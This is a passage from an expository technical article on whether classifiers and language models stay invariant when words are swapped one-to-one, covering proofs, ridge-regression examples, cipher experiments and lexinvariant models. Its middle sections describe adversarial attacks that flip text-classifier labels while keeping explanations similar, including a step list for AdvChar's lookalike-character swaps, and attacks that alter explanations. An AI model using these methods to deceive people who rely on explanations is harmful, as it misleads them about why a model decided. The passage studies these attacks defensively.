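This is less of a restriction than it seems, because the generator gives most of the fixed words little general importance. In this pool, s reaches one half between ranks 106 and 107, almost exactly where the ties begin. That match is partly a coincidence of the pool's size. In a pool with counts of 100,000/r and about 1.17 million running words, s passes one half at about rank 85, but at least the first 316 words have unique counts, so a couple of hundred moderately important words would also be fixed.

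Real texts do not follow the formula exactly. *Corrections of Zipf's and Heaps' Laws Derived from Hapax Rate Models* (2023) treats the literal law as only a theoretical idealisation. The pool above matches what *Types, Tokens, and Hapaxes* (Davis, 2019) calls a perfect Zipf distribution, in which N/(n(n + 1)) of the N distinct words occur exactly n times. Half of them occur once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times. Davis argues that a text passes through this state at a certain length, and that the share of its distinct words that occur only once is above half before that length and below half after it.

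In Davis's data, 55% of the distinct words in William Blake's *Poems* occur once, against 32% in the King James Bible, which is about 120 times as long. *Application of a Quantum Ensemble Model to Linguistic Analysis* (2010) gives a typical range of 40% to 60% for large texts, so the Bible's share is unusually low. The contrast is much greater in running text, where once-only words make up about 12% of Blake's *Poems* and 0.4% of the Bible. A longer pool gives better estimates of word frequency, but a smaller share of its text consists of once-only words, which σ can rearrange most freely.

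### Words of nearly equal frequency

An obvious remedy is to allow near-ties, as researchers do in experiments with approximate frequency matching. Let P(w) and P(σ(w)) differ by at most δ for every word, and keep the other assumptions. Then t stays exactly the same, since it doesn't depend on the source pool. For s,

|s(σ(w)) − s(w)| = ε |P(w) − P(σ(w))| / ((ε + P(w))(ε + P(σ(w)))) ≤ δ/ε

The inequality holds because each factor in the denominator is at least ε. In the Zipf pool, a word that occurs 10 times and one that occurs 11 times differ in probability by 1/93,668. With ε = 0.001, the bound on the change in s is 0.0107, and the actual change is 0.0086.

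The bound is much too loose for common words. Swapping the second and third most common words gives a bound of 17.8 on a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1, while the actual change is only 0.009. In this pool, swapping any word with its neighbour in rank changes s by about 0.01 or less. Allowing near-ties would therefore let every word be swapped while barely affecting s.

The attention scores could still change substantially, because the biLSTM, the multiplication by v and the softmax could each amplify a small difference in the inputs. The standard way to limit amplification is a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that a function's output never changes by more than K times the change in its input.

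Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of one half, where many earlier analyses had assumed 1. The result holds for a whole family of norms, including the one that measures a change by its largest entry, and no smaller constant is valid.

If the biLSTM has a constant K, with the largest entry as the measure of size, the three steps combine to give

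max |α̃ᵢ − αᵢ| ≤ ½ · ‖v‖₁ · K · δ/ε

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. With invented values of 10 for ‖v‖₁K and 0.01 for δ/ε, no attention score could move by more than 0.05. That would still be a weak guarantee for a text of 20 words, in which the average score is itself 0.05.

The missing number is K. A recurrent network feeds its internal state back into itself at every step, so a small change at the first word can grow along the text. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, note that when perturbations keep growing, no single bound holds for sequences of every length. They computed certified bounds for networks that predict the levels in a simulated system of water tanks. The bounds were about 1% above the largest amplification they found by sampling and searching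 for short sequences, and about 30% above it for longer ones. However, these were plain recurrent networks trained to be stable, and a biLSTM is more complicated.

A biLSTM consists of two LSTMs, one for each direction, and each carries a running memory called the cell state. According to *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018), the LSTM's update has no Lipschitz constant unless the cell state stays bounded. Bounded weights and inputs keep the cell state bounded. Stricter conditions on the weights make the update contractive, meaning that the effect of a change in the state shrinks at every step. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) gives another sufficient condition on the weights for a related kind of stability.

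Bao and colleagues mention no such condition when they describe training the biLSTM, which has 50 hidden units. One could still try to bound K for a particular trained generator and a maximum text length. The bound would probably have to be approximate, because computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for networks without recurrence, as *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) points out.

Dropping the biLSTM should make the near-tie bound much simpler to calculate, but it lowers accuracy by 1.8 points. The version without it scores each word separately, so a change at one word cannot build up along the text before the softmax.

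### Counts in the proof, embeddings in the model

With only a few support texts, estimating P(y|w) from raw counts often fails. As with "goal", t is infinite for every word seen under only one label, which in a 1-shot episode includes every word found in exactly one support text. A word that occurs in no support text gives 0/0. The substitution doesn't change which positions are infinite or undefined, so the symmetry in the proof still holds, but a biLSTM can't process either value.

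Add-one smoothing fixes both problems. Adding any other positive constant a to each count would also preserve the invariance, but the size of t depends heavily on a. For "goal", t is 1.778 with a = 1 and 5.408 with a = 0.1. Smoothing also helps with near-ties. It bounds t for any given support set, and the argument that an LSTM's cell state stays bounded requires bounded inputs.

The larger problem is that the trained model gets t from a linear classifier over embeddings instead of from counts. Renaming the words generally changes the embeddings, which changes the estimate of P(y|w).

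A small example with invented one-number embeddings shows how. The embedding of "goal" is 1, "vote" is −1, "match" is 0.5 and "tax" is −0.5. The sport text is "goal goal" and the politics text is "vote vote", so their average embeddings are 1 and −1. The classifier uses ridge regression, which is least-squares fitting with a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of 1, the fitted weights are 1/3 for sport and −1/3 for politics. Multiplying these by the embedding of "goal" and applying a softmax gives a probability of 0.66 for sport, and t is 1.561.

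Swapping "goal" with "match" and "vote" with "tax" throughout the episode changes the average embeddings to 0.5 and −0.5. The refitted weights stay the same, but "match" has only half the embedding of "goal", so its probability for sport is 0.58 and t is 1.472. If all four words are equally frequent in the unchanged source pool, every condition in the theorem's statement holds, yet t still changes. There are exceptions, such as when σ rotates all the embeddings together, but there is no reason to expect an ordinary word swap to do that.

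Estimating t with a classifier over embeddings makes sense when there are only five short support texts, because most words in a query are likely to be unseen and counting would give them all the same t. The classifier can judge an unseen word by its resemblance to words in the labelled examples. It could connect "grandma" in a query with "grandmother" in the support set. But this depends on the identity of the words, which the theorem requires the generator to ignore.

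This use of embeddings is compatible with the finding that giving them directly to the generator lowers accuracy. The linear classifier reduces each embedding to a single number, and the model refits the classifier for every episode, which leaves less opportunity to memorise which words mattered in training.

The theorem therefore applies to a version of the model that counts words, while the accuracy figures for the full model come from the version that estimates t from embeddings. The generator without t never estimates P(y|w), so its attention scores are invariant under equal-frequency swaps without any change to the model Bao and colleagues trained.

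## Why predictions can change when attention does not

Bao and colleagues note that the predicted label can change even when the attention scores stay the same, because a substitution also changes the embeddings. No experiment in their paper or its appendices applies such a substitution, so they do not report how often labels change. Later work on language models measured accuracy after one-to-one swaps.

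### From attention scores to a label

Write φ(x) for the attention-weighted sum of embeddings that represents a text x. The model fits a ridge regressor to the support set. Let Φ be a matrix whose rows are the representations of the support texts. Let Y be a matrix with a row for each of those texts, containing 1 in the column of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The regressor is the weight matrix W that minimises

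‖ΦW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The number λ > 0 sets the penalty on large weights, and the model learns its value during meta-training. The solution has an exact formula:

W = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying φ(q) by W gives a query text q one score for each class. The model then multiplies the scores by a positive number, adds a constant and applies a softmax, none of which affects which class comes first.

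The method comes from *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2018). The matrix to be inverted has only one row per support text (five in a 5-way 1-shot episode), so fitting a new regressor for every episode takes almost no longer than running a prototypical network.

A substitution that meets the theorem's conditions keeps every αᵢ but replaces each e(xᵢ) with e(σ(xᵢ)). This changes Φ, and therefore W, as well as the representation of the query. These changes sometimes cancel out, but in general they do not.

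### A swap that flips the label

The simplest example uses one-word texts. The softmax then has only one word to weight, so the attention score is always 1, whatever the generator has learned and however it estimates t. The example therefore applies both to the model that Bao and colleagues trained and to the word-counting version in the proof.

Suppose six words are equally common in the source pool, and σ swaps "goal" with "tax", "vote" with "penalty", and "striker" with "keeper". Each word has an invented embedding of two numbers. The first roughly measures how sporting the word is, and the second how political. The ridge penalty λ is 1.

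| Episode | Sport example | Politics example | Query | Score for sport | Score for politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | goal (1, 0) | vote (0, 1) | striker (0.9, 0.1) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| After σ | tax (0, 1) | penalty (0.8, 0.2) | keeper (1, 0) | −0.05 | 0.48 |

In the original episode, ΦΦᵀ + I is twice the identity matrix, so W is half the identity matrix and the scores are half the query's embedding. After the swap,

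ΦΦᵀ + I = [2, 0.2; 0.2, 1.68]

with a semicolon between the rows. The first row of W becomes (−0.048, 0.482), and since the query is now (1, 0), that row is also its pair of scores. The label changes from sport to politics, although σ is a bijection, preserves frequency and applies to both the support set and the query set.

The regressor's answer, politics, is sensible given those two examples, because "penalty" is the support word most like "keeper" and is labeled politics. The original classifier worked because "striker" resembled "goal". The substitution removed that resemblance, since "keeper" and "tax" have nothing in common in these embeddings.

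### When the scores would stay the same

Substituting the formula for W into the query's scores gives

scores(q) = k(K + λI)⁻¹Y

Here K = ΦΦᵀ contains the inner products between the support texts, and k is the row of inner products between the query and each support text. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The embeddings affect the scores only through these inner products.

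For two texts x and z with attention scores αᵢ and βⱼ, the inner product is

φ(x)·φ(z) = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢβⱼ e(xᵢ)·e(zⱼ)

The theorem keeps αᵢ and βⱼ fixed. The class scores are therefore certain to stay the same if

e(σ(u))·e(σ(v)) = e(u)·e(v)

for every pair of words u and v in the episode, including pairs in which u and v are the same word. By a standard result in linear algebra, this holds exactly when a single rotation or reflection carries the embedding of every word in the episode to that of its replacement. The swap above fails the test, because the inner product of "goal" and "striker" is 0.9 and that of "tax" and "keeper" is 0.

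This condition would also make the proof apply to the trained model. The linear classifier that estimates t penalises the overall size of its weights, which a rotation does not change. If the model fits this classifier to its exact minimum, rotating all the embeddings also rotates the fitted weights and leaves t unchanged.

In *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024), Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues call a learning algorithm rotation invariant if applying the same rotation or reflection to both the training examples and the test input leaves its predictions unchanged. Ridge regression has this property. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves a similar result for kernel regression, which replaces the inner product with some other measure of similarity. Kernel regression without a penalty is unaffected by a group of transformations if and only if its similarity measure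 is. Conversely, a theorem of Hermann Weyl, restated in *Structuring Representation Geometry with Rotationally Equivariant Contrastive Learning* (2023), implies that any function of several vectors that is unchanged by rotations and reflections can be computed from their inner products alone.

The argument depends on refitting the classifier in each episode. Bao and colleagues also tested their attention scores with a prototypical network, which passes each text through a hidden layer with weights learned during meta-training. Those weights would not rotate with the embeddings, so the predictions could change even if every inner product stayed the same.

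### How much change the label can tolerate

A label can survive without the scores staying exactly the same. Let m be the gap between the winning class's score and a rival's. Let z be a column with 1 for each support text of the winning class, −1 for each text of the rival and 0 for the others. Then m = k(K + λI)⁻¹z. If a substitution changes k to k̃ and K to K̃, the new gap m̃ satisfies

|m̃ − m| ≤ ‖z‖ · ( ‖k̃ − k‖/λ + ‖k‖ · ‖K̃ − K‖/λ² )

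For a vector, ‖·‖ is its length, and for a matrix it is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The bound holds because K and K̃ are matrices of inner products, so multiplying by (K + λI)⁻¹ or (K̃ + λI)⁻¹ can't stretch a vector by more than 1/λ. If the right-hand side is smaller than m for every rival class, the label cannot change.

In the original episode above, m is 0.40. Suppose σ instead replaces "goal" with "match" (0.95, 0.05) and "vote" with "ballot" (0.05, 0.95), and leaves "striker" alone. The bound on the change is 0.32, which is less than m, so the label cannot change. The gap actually falls only from 0.400 to 0.398. For the swap that flipped the label, the bound is 2.1, which is too large to guarantee that the label stays the same.

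This calculation checks one substitution at a time. Certifying every frequency-preserving substitution would require a bound on the worst one, and equal frequency does not limit how far apart two words' embeddings can be.

### Why ordinary embeddings fail the test

One-hot vectors keep the same inner products under every bijection of the vocabulary. A one-hot vector has one entry per vocabulary word, with 1 in its own word's position and 0 everywhere else. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 if the words are the same and 0 if they differ, and a bijection never makes different words equal or equal words different. With one-hot vectors and a generator that counts words, the theorem would therefore extend to the predictions. It would then certify robustness, but only to substitutions that apply the same bijection to the support set and the query set.

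However, the classifier could then no longer use similarities between words. In the example, "striker" would have an inner product of 0 with both "goal" and "vote", so both classes would score 0. The classifier could label a query only by using the words it shares with the support texts.

Warmuth and colleagues argue more generally that a rotation-invariant algorithm cannot be especially good at the version of a problem that occurs in practice, because it has the same average error on every rotated version. They prove a minimum error for all such algorithms on a noisy task in which only one input feature matters, and show that simple algorithms without the invariance do much better. They add that the argument extends to other groups of transformations. For renaming, it implies that a classifier whose predictions stay the same under every bijection cannot benefit from the fact that strikers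 score goals.

Bao and colleagues' model benefits from knowledge of how words relate to each other, because it uses fastText embeddings trained in advance on a large amount of text. There is no reason to expect that swapping two equally common words at random will preserve those relationships.

An experiment in Bao and colleagues' appendix suggests how much the relationships matter. Adjusting the embeddings during meta-training lowered their model's 5-shot accuracy on Amazon reviews from 81.2% to 78.9%, and that of a prototypical network using average embeddings from 52.0% to 41.3%. They attribute such losses to training that distorts the original geometry by moving the words it encounters and leaving the others in place. Accuracy did not fall in every case. Their own model barely changed on the smaller Reuters collection, and a ridge regressor on plain averages improved on Amazon.

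The experiments also used BERT embeddings for the headlines and the sentences about relations. BERT computes a word's vector from the whole sentence, so swapping one word can also change the vectors of the unaltered words around it. A condition on fixed pairs of word embeddings would therefore not be enough with BERT.

### Attacks that change the label but keep the explanation

Attackers can also exploit the fact that importance scores and predictions can change without each other. They usually target explanation methods, which score each word's importance to a prediction. These scores differ from the attention scores in Bao and colleagues' model, but people use them in a similar way, to see which words a classifier relied on.

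Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChar*, built an attack that changes the label while keeping the explanation similar. It alters characters rather than replacing whole words. The attacker can submit texts and see both the label and the explanation, and proceeds as follows:

- Rank the words by their importance in the explanation.
- In the most important word, replace a character with one that looks similar to a person but is unfamiliar to the model.
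- If the label has not changed, keep the alteration and go on to the next word.
- Stop when the label changes, or when the ranking of the words has shifted by more than a set amount.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested seven language models with three explanation methods. LIME repeatedly deletes random words and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the words, and saliency maps measure how sensitive the output is to each word's embedding. On short film reviews, the attack altered about two characters and changed 65% to 73% of the labels on average, depending on the explanation method. On news stories, it changed 53% to 75%.

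Overlap measures how similar two explanations are, and is 1 when they are identical. On the film reviews, it was 0.57 for one model explained by SHAP and 0.77 for another explained by LIME. For TextBugger, an older character-level attack, it was only 0.28 to 0.36. The values for TextFooler, the synonym attack described earlier, fell between those of the other two attacks, although TextFooler is not designed to preserve explanations.

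When Abdukhamidov and colleagues tailored the attack on BERT to LIME and then explained the altered reviews with SHAP, the overlap was only 0.12, so a second explanation method would probably reveal the change. Converting lookalike characters back to ordinary ones cut the attack's success rate against BERT to 14%, but that defence would not work against word substitutions.

The effect also occurs in classifiers of measurements over time, such as heart recordings. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that forces such a classifier to output a label the attacker chose, while keeping the explanation close to the one for the original class. A stable explanation, even a plausible one, is therefore poor evidence that the prediction is stable.

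### Attacks that change the explanation but keep the label

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, did the reverse, using word substitutions to change the explanation while keeping the predicted label. Their attack first masks each word in turn and measures how much the explanation changes. Starting with the word that has the greatest effect, it tries up to 15 near-synonyms with the same part of speech. Among those that keep the label, it chooses the one that changes the explanation most.

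The experiments covered six kinds of classifier and five datasets, and measured the correlation between the importance scores before and after the attack. In one film review, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" reduced the correlation to below 0.2, while the classifier remained 99% confident that the review was positive. Another example is less convincing as a synonym attack, because it replaces "rumsfeld" with "clinton" in a news story.

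The attacks targeted three kinds of explanation, including attention, so their results are the most direct comparison with the theorem. Synonym swaps changed the attention weights of an LSTM and of BERT-like models without changing the label. Attention was more stable in the BERT-like models than in the LSTM, though BERT's later layers were more fragile than its earlier ones. The theorem does not cover any of these models.

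Part of the change in an explanation may come from the explanation method. LIME's results depend on which words it randomly deletes, so running it twice on the same text can give different results. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured this variation separately. They also did not replace the highest-ranked words, because doing so would directly change the list of important words.

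For a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews, 83% of LIME's top five words stayed in the top five when LIME was rerun on the unaltered text. This fell to 80% after random swaps between similar words and 72% after Burger and colleagues' attack. The attack has a real effect, but most of the 28% turnover would have occurred without it. The change can be larger in individual cases. In one patient's description of symptoms, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved the word "joint" (in "joint pain") from third place to eleventh, while the predicted diagnosis remained peptic ulcers.

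Success is harder to define for attacks on explanations than for attacks on labels. A label either changes or does not, but *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) points out that there is no natural threshold for how much an explanation must change. Research on the problem has continued with other kinds of model. For example, *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) studies systems that combine images and text.

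### Training for both

Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, argue that a robust model should give the same prediction for the same reasons. Ordinary adversarial training adds attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data, which targets only the prediction. Their method, FLAT, also learns an importance score for every word in the vocabulary, multiplies each word's embedding by its score before classification, and penalises differences between the scores of a word and its substitute. Training with FLAT therefore encourages something close to what the theorem guarantees by design, but for synonyms instead of equally common words.

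They attacked each trained model with TextFooler and compared the explanations of the original and altered texts. The results for BERT on news stories were:

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Rank correlation of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.8% | 0.39 |
| Adversarial | 30.7% | 0.25 |
| FLAT | 32.3% | 0.45 |

Adversarial training made the labels harder to change but the explanations less consistent. FLAT improved both robustness and consistency, and its penalty on importance scores seems to have contributed to the robustness. When Chen and Ji removed that penalty from an LSTM trained on film reviews, accuracy under attack fell from 17.8% to 10.0%.

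Similar importance scores for synonyms thus appear to help protect the label, but the protection is far from complete. On the same film reviews, BERT trained with FLAT classified 91.5% of the unaltered texts correctly, but only 12.4% under attack by TextFooler.

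## Language models given text with words swapped one-to-one

*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the theorem's setting, using large language models instead of Bao and colleagues' classifier. The experiment applied the same one-to-one word swaps to a set of labelled examples and to the text that a model then had to label. It measured accuracy, which the theorem does not address, and did not compare attention scores.

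The models learned each task from the prompt alone, without any change to their weights. A prompt might contain 20 product reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review for the model to label. The labelled reviews correspond to the support set and the new review to the query. The pre-training text roughly corresponds to the source pool, since the swaps do not change it.

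Fang and colleagues wanted to know whether models really learn from such prompts or only recognise tasks from pre-training. Text with a random set of swaps is very unlikely to have appeared in the pre-training data, so a model that handles it has probably learned something from the examples.

### How the swaps work

The swaps act on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. Fang and colleagues built each prompt as follows:

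- Sort the model's vocabulary into ten groups of similar frequency, using counts from Wikipedia.
- Choose a share of the vocabulary, called the shuffle rate, and rearrange those tokens at random within their groups.
- Apply the mapping to every input text in the prompt, but not to the labels.
- Where possible, pick labelled examples that contain the tokens the mapping changes in the test text.

The frequency matching is much looser than the theorem requires. In one published example, "to" becomes "Swift" and "is" becomes "Sr", so "allows us to hope" turns into "allows us Swift hope". Such a swap would greatly change the general importance s(w) in Bao and colleagues' model. However, the mapping is still a bijection, and it applies equally to the examples and the test text.

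The control condition changes the same tokens but draws a new random replacement at every occurrence, so "school" might become "apple" in one line and "river" in the next. A fixed mapping that merges words, such as one that always turns both "film" and "picture" into "movie", also breaks the theorem's bijection condition, but it is consistent, so a model could still learn that "movie" tends to appear in positive reviews. The experiment compares a consistent, reversible mapping with random replacements that are neither, so it can't show how much of the mapping's benefit depends on reversibility.

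The control texts may also contain more rare tokens, which could account for part of the gap. In the paper's formal definition, the control draws from all the shuffled tokens, not just those in the same frequency group, though the experiments may not have followed that definition literally.

### What a consistent mapping is worth

The experiments covered four tasks. Two were sentiment classification, using short film reviews from SST-2 and Amazon reviews of beauty products. In HellaSwag, the model picks the best of four continuations of a passage, and in WinoGrande, it decides which of two nouns fills a gap. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in per cent with 20 labelled examples, first for the control and then for the one-to-one mapping.

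| Task | Shuffle rate | Chance | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.5 | about 50 | 58.3 / 63.1 | 69.0 / 73.5 | 67.7 / 72.7 | 70.5 / 74.2 |
| Amazon | 0.6 | about 50 | 64.7 / 72.3 | 72.6 / 77.9 | 77.2 / 80.2 | 80.8 / 85.0 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 25 | 29.7 / 31.9 | 52.8 / 62.3 | 25.9 / 26.1 | 37.1 / 36.6 |
| WinoGrande | 0.1 | 50 | 53.7 / 55.5 | 61.3 / 62.5 | 53.4 / 53.1 | 63.5 / 63.5 |

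The one-to-one mapping did better than the control in 13 of the 16 comparisons. More examples helped on Amazon reviews, where Llama 3.1 8B reached 82.6% with 50 examples, against 72.5% for the control. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, extra examples made little difference to the gap between the mapping and the control.

Fang and colleagues also tested a version of the same model trained to follow instructions and a version with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. Both were usually more accurate than the original under either kind of swap, but the gap between the two kinds of swap was about the same size. Accuracy was higher with the one-to-one mapping in all 72 comparisons across these three models, four tasks and six different numbers of examples. This consistency is better evidence than the paper's significance tests, whose results don't follow the size of the gaps. OLMo's gain of 0.2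 points on HellaSwag is reported as significant, while Llama's gain of 2.0 points on the same task has a p-value of 0.627.

The cases in which the gap vanished or reversed can be partly explained. OLMo was close to chance on both HellaSwag and WinoGrande, so its accuracy had little room to fall. On WinoGrande, only a tenth of the vocabulary was swapped, which left little to decipher. Gemma's result on HellaSwag is harder to explain, because it was well above chance and the shuffle rate was higher. Fang and colleagues suspected that these two tasks were too complex and tried swapping only nouns. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap then shrank from 2.2 to 1.5 points on HellaSwag and grew from 1.8 to 2.4 on WinoGrande.

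None of these gaps measures the total accuracy lost to the swaps, since both conditions alter the text. Fang and colleagues plot accuracy against the shuffle rate but do not give a number for unaltered text. In their plot for Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon reviews, accuracy falls smoothly as the shuffle rate rises, even though the mapping stays one-to-one. The gap over the control is largest at shuffle rates between 0.4 and 0.6. Above about 0.7, the task becomes very hard under either kind of swap. Consistent renaming thus preserves some, but not all, of what the model needs.

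### Deciphering or counting

A model could benefit from a consistent mapping in two ways. It could infer that "today" now stands for "love" and interpret the text accordingly, or it could associate "today" with positive reviews without connecting it to "love". The second way needs only the count of each token under each label. A bijection preserves these counts, as in the proof of the theorem, but the control scrambles them. The choice of examples also favours the second way, because the labelled reviews contain tokens from the test review.

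To look for signs that Llama deciphers swapped words, Fang and colleagues examined its internal layers as it processed Amazon reviews in which 30 common words had been swapped one-to-one. They used the "logit lens", which converts a layer's internal state into a ranking of possible next tokens, to compare the ranks of the original word and its substitute just before each swapped word. At first, the original ranked higher. After several occurrences, the substitute ranked higher in the deeper layers, while the control showed no such trend.

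They interpret this as a sign that the model begins to solve the cipher, though they call the evidence weak. One would expect the same result from a model that merely raises the probability of words it has recently seen, because the same substitute recurs often in the one-to-one condition and rarely in the control. A stronger test would check whether the model treats "today" like "love" in a context where "today" had not appeared.

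### Why fixed embeddings cause a loss

Models lose accuracy under a one-to-one mapping because their embeddings are not reordered to match it. A lemma in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) states that if the vocabulary is renamed by any bijection, and the rows of the model's embedding table and output layer are reordered to match, the model gives every renamed text exactly the probability it gave the original. This holds because the rest of the network receives only vectors, not tokens.

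Fang and colleagues reordered the tokens but left the embedding table unchanged. Where "Swift" replaces "to", the network therefore receives the embedding of "Swift". The same mismatch flipped the ridge regressor's label in the earlier example.

### A model without fixed word meanings

One can avoid the mismatch by giving the tokens no fixed embeddings in the first place. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, define a language model as lexinvariant if

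p(x₁, …, x_n) = p(π(x₁), …, π(x_n))

for every text and every bijection π of the vocabulary. A lexinvariant model that reads letters must find "a big banana" exactly as probable as "e cop cekeke". This is a much stronger property than the one Bao and colleagues proved, since it concerns the model's output and has no frequency condition.

To build such a model, Huang and colleagues draw new random vectors for each text, one per token, and use them everywhere in the model, including the output layer. The vectors show which tokens in a text are the same but not what any token means. In many dimensions, independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so they behave much like the one-hot vectors discussed earlier. The invariance strictly holds only for the average over all random draws, and a single draw can give slightly different probabilities.

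In principle, a lexinvariant model can still predict text well if the text is long enough. Let p be the true distribution of a language with d symbols, and let p′ be the average of p over all d! ways of renaming them. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any small ε and δ, the average distance between the next-symbol predictions of p and p′ is at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ, once the text has length

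T ≥ (d/ε⁴) · polylog(d, 1/ε, 1/δ)

where polylog stands for a factor that grows only as a power of logarithms. Their proof treats each renaming as a forecaster and gives more weight to those that have predicted well so far.

A simpler argument shows why the cost is limited. One of the d! terms in the average is the true language itself, so p′(x) is at least p(x)/d! for every text x. Taking logarithms,

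−ln p′(x) ≤ −ln p(x) + ln(d!)

The left side measures how badly p′ predicts the whole text. It exceeds the best possible value by at most ln(d!), regardless of the text's length, so the average excess per symbol approaches zero as the text grows. For an alphabet of 128 characters, ln(d!) is about 496, and the bound falls to 0.1 per character after roughly 5,000 characters. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, ln(d!) is about 300,000, and the bound reaches 0.1 per token after about 3 million tokens. Real texts may need less, but the difference in length needed for letters and words is very large.

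The trained models show the same pattern. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next symbol. At a perplexity of 2, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. After 511 characters of mixed English text and code, the lexinvariant model had a perplexity of 3.38 (about 1.76 bits per character), compared with 2.00 (1 bit) for an ordinary model of the same size. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed much more slowly, because most tokens appear only once or twice in a 512-token text. The gap closed faster on program code than on Wikipedia articles.

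The character model also deciphers text. Huang and colleagues trained a small network to read the original letters from the model's internal state. By the end of a 512-character text, this network recovered the letter mapping with 99.6% precision. In one passage, they replaced every "b" with "z". As the model read further, its guesses for the original letter narrowed from b, h, c and m to b alone.

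Ignoring token identity helps when the symbols have no meaning. In a lookup task, the model reads pairs such as "A->2 C->4" and must complete "C->". With the 32,000-token vocabulary and symbols drawn at random, the lexinvariant model trained on mixed text was right 92.1% of the time and the ordinary model 21.5%. The advantage depends partly on how rare the symbols normally are. When Huang and colleagues drew them in proportion to their normal frequency, the ordinary model's accuracy rose to 61.2%. Among character models trained on Wikipedia and tested with the same sampling, the ordinary model scored 75.6% and the lexinvariant one 63.5%.

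Huang and colleagues consider full lexinvariance unsuitable for most practical tasks, because the text would have to supply every definition and fact the model needs. They tried a compromise in which a random fifth of the tokens lose their usual meaning in each text. On a broad collection of language tasks, the compromise was 25% more likely to help than to harm. They suggest it might also make models less sensitive to attacks, but did not test this.

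Even full lexinvariance would not stop the usual word-substitution attack, which changes the test text but not the labelled examples.

### Learning to undo a renaming

A model with ordinary fixed embeddings can also learn to handle renaming if its training includes enough renamed text. Shen and Smith (2025), in *ALICE*, trained a small network to solve letter-substitution puzzles made from famous quotations. After training on about 1,500 different ciphers, it could solve new ones from the roughly 4 × 10²⁶ possible. It got about 1% of characters wrong in texts shorter than 128 characters and 0.06% in longer ones. In texts of fewer than 30 characters it often made five or more errors, as expected, since texts that short usually have several valid solutions.

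Shen and Smith expected fixed embeddings to hurt performance, since the letter A means something different in every puzzle. But the version they built to compute embeddings from the text did no better. Fixed embeddings therefore seem to be a problem mainly when training has given them meanings that the renaming contradicts. The network's performance isn't guaranteed, though, and a cipher that swaps 26 letters is far easier to solve from a short text than one that swaps thousands of words.

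### When names carry no meaning

In logic and programming, variable names are arbitrary, so a model can ignore them without losing information. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, built a network that is exactly invariant to renaming such symbols, without using random vectors. It makes one copy of the input for each renameable symbol. In each copy, that symbol has one embedding and all the other renameable symbols share another. The network processes every copy with the same weights and averages them. Renaming the symbols only reorders the copies, which doesn't change the average, so the network gives the same answer with the symbols renamed.

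The invariance improved accuracy. In one task, finding truth values that satisfy a logical formula, Işık and Li trained models on data in which the symbols always appeared in the same order in the answers. An ordinary network solved 41.6% of the test formulas, and the invariant network solved 98.0%. But computing time grows in proportion to the number of renameable symbols. The method was practical with ten symbols, and Işık and Li expect hundreds to require too much computation. A vocabulary of words would be far too large.

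Işık and Li also tested GPT-5.2, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, which solved 99.7% of the formulas. They then renamed the symbols in every possible way, reversed the renaming in each answer, and scored the agreement from 0% (all the answers differ) to 100% (all are the same). GPT-5.2 scored 43.0% on formulas with three symbols and 1.0% on those with five, so its accuracy on this task evidently does not depend on invariance to renaming. A formula can have many correct solutions, so the answers could vary and still be correct. Some of the variation may also come from randomness in how the model generates text.

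Language models rely more on names in programming. Işık and Li cite a 2026 study by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska in which accuracy on coding tasks fell by up to 70% after changes that preserve a program's behaviour, such as renaming its variables.

### Reasoning models and nonsense words

Newer models than those Fang and colleagues tested can recover much more from renamed text. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) replaced the content words of English passages with invented ones such as "phlaint", keeping each replacement consistent within a passage. They left grammatical endings and words like "the" and "with" unchanged, then asked models to translate the passages back into English without giving them any examples.

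Lupyan and Yang scored each translation by how similar its embedding was to that of the original passage. On 150 passages of fiction, screenplays and speech, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.59, compared with a baseline of 0.43 for matching each translation with a different passage of the same genre. Only models that reason at length before answering succeeded. Models with pre-training alone, like most of those Fang and colleagues tested, could not do the task.

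Memorization explains some of the best results, such as a passage from *Great Expectations* that the model recovered almost word for word, with a score of 0.99. But unpublished student essays averaged 0.61, compared with 0.69 for passages on the same topics that the model had seen in training. With only nine pairs, this difference was not statistically reliable. Words that occurred more often in a passage were easier to translate, as one would expect if consistent repetition provides clues.

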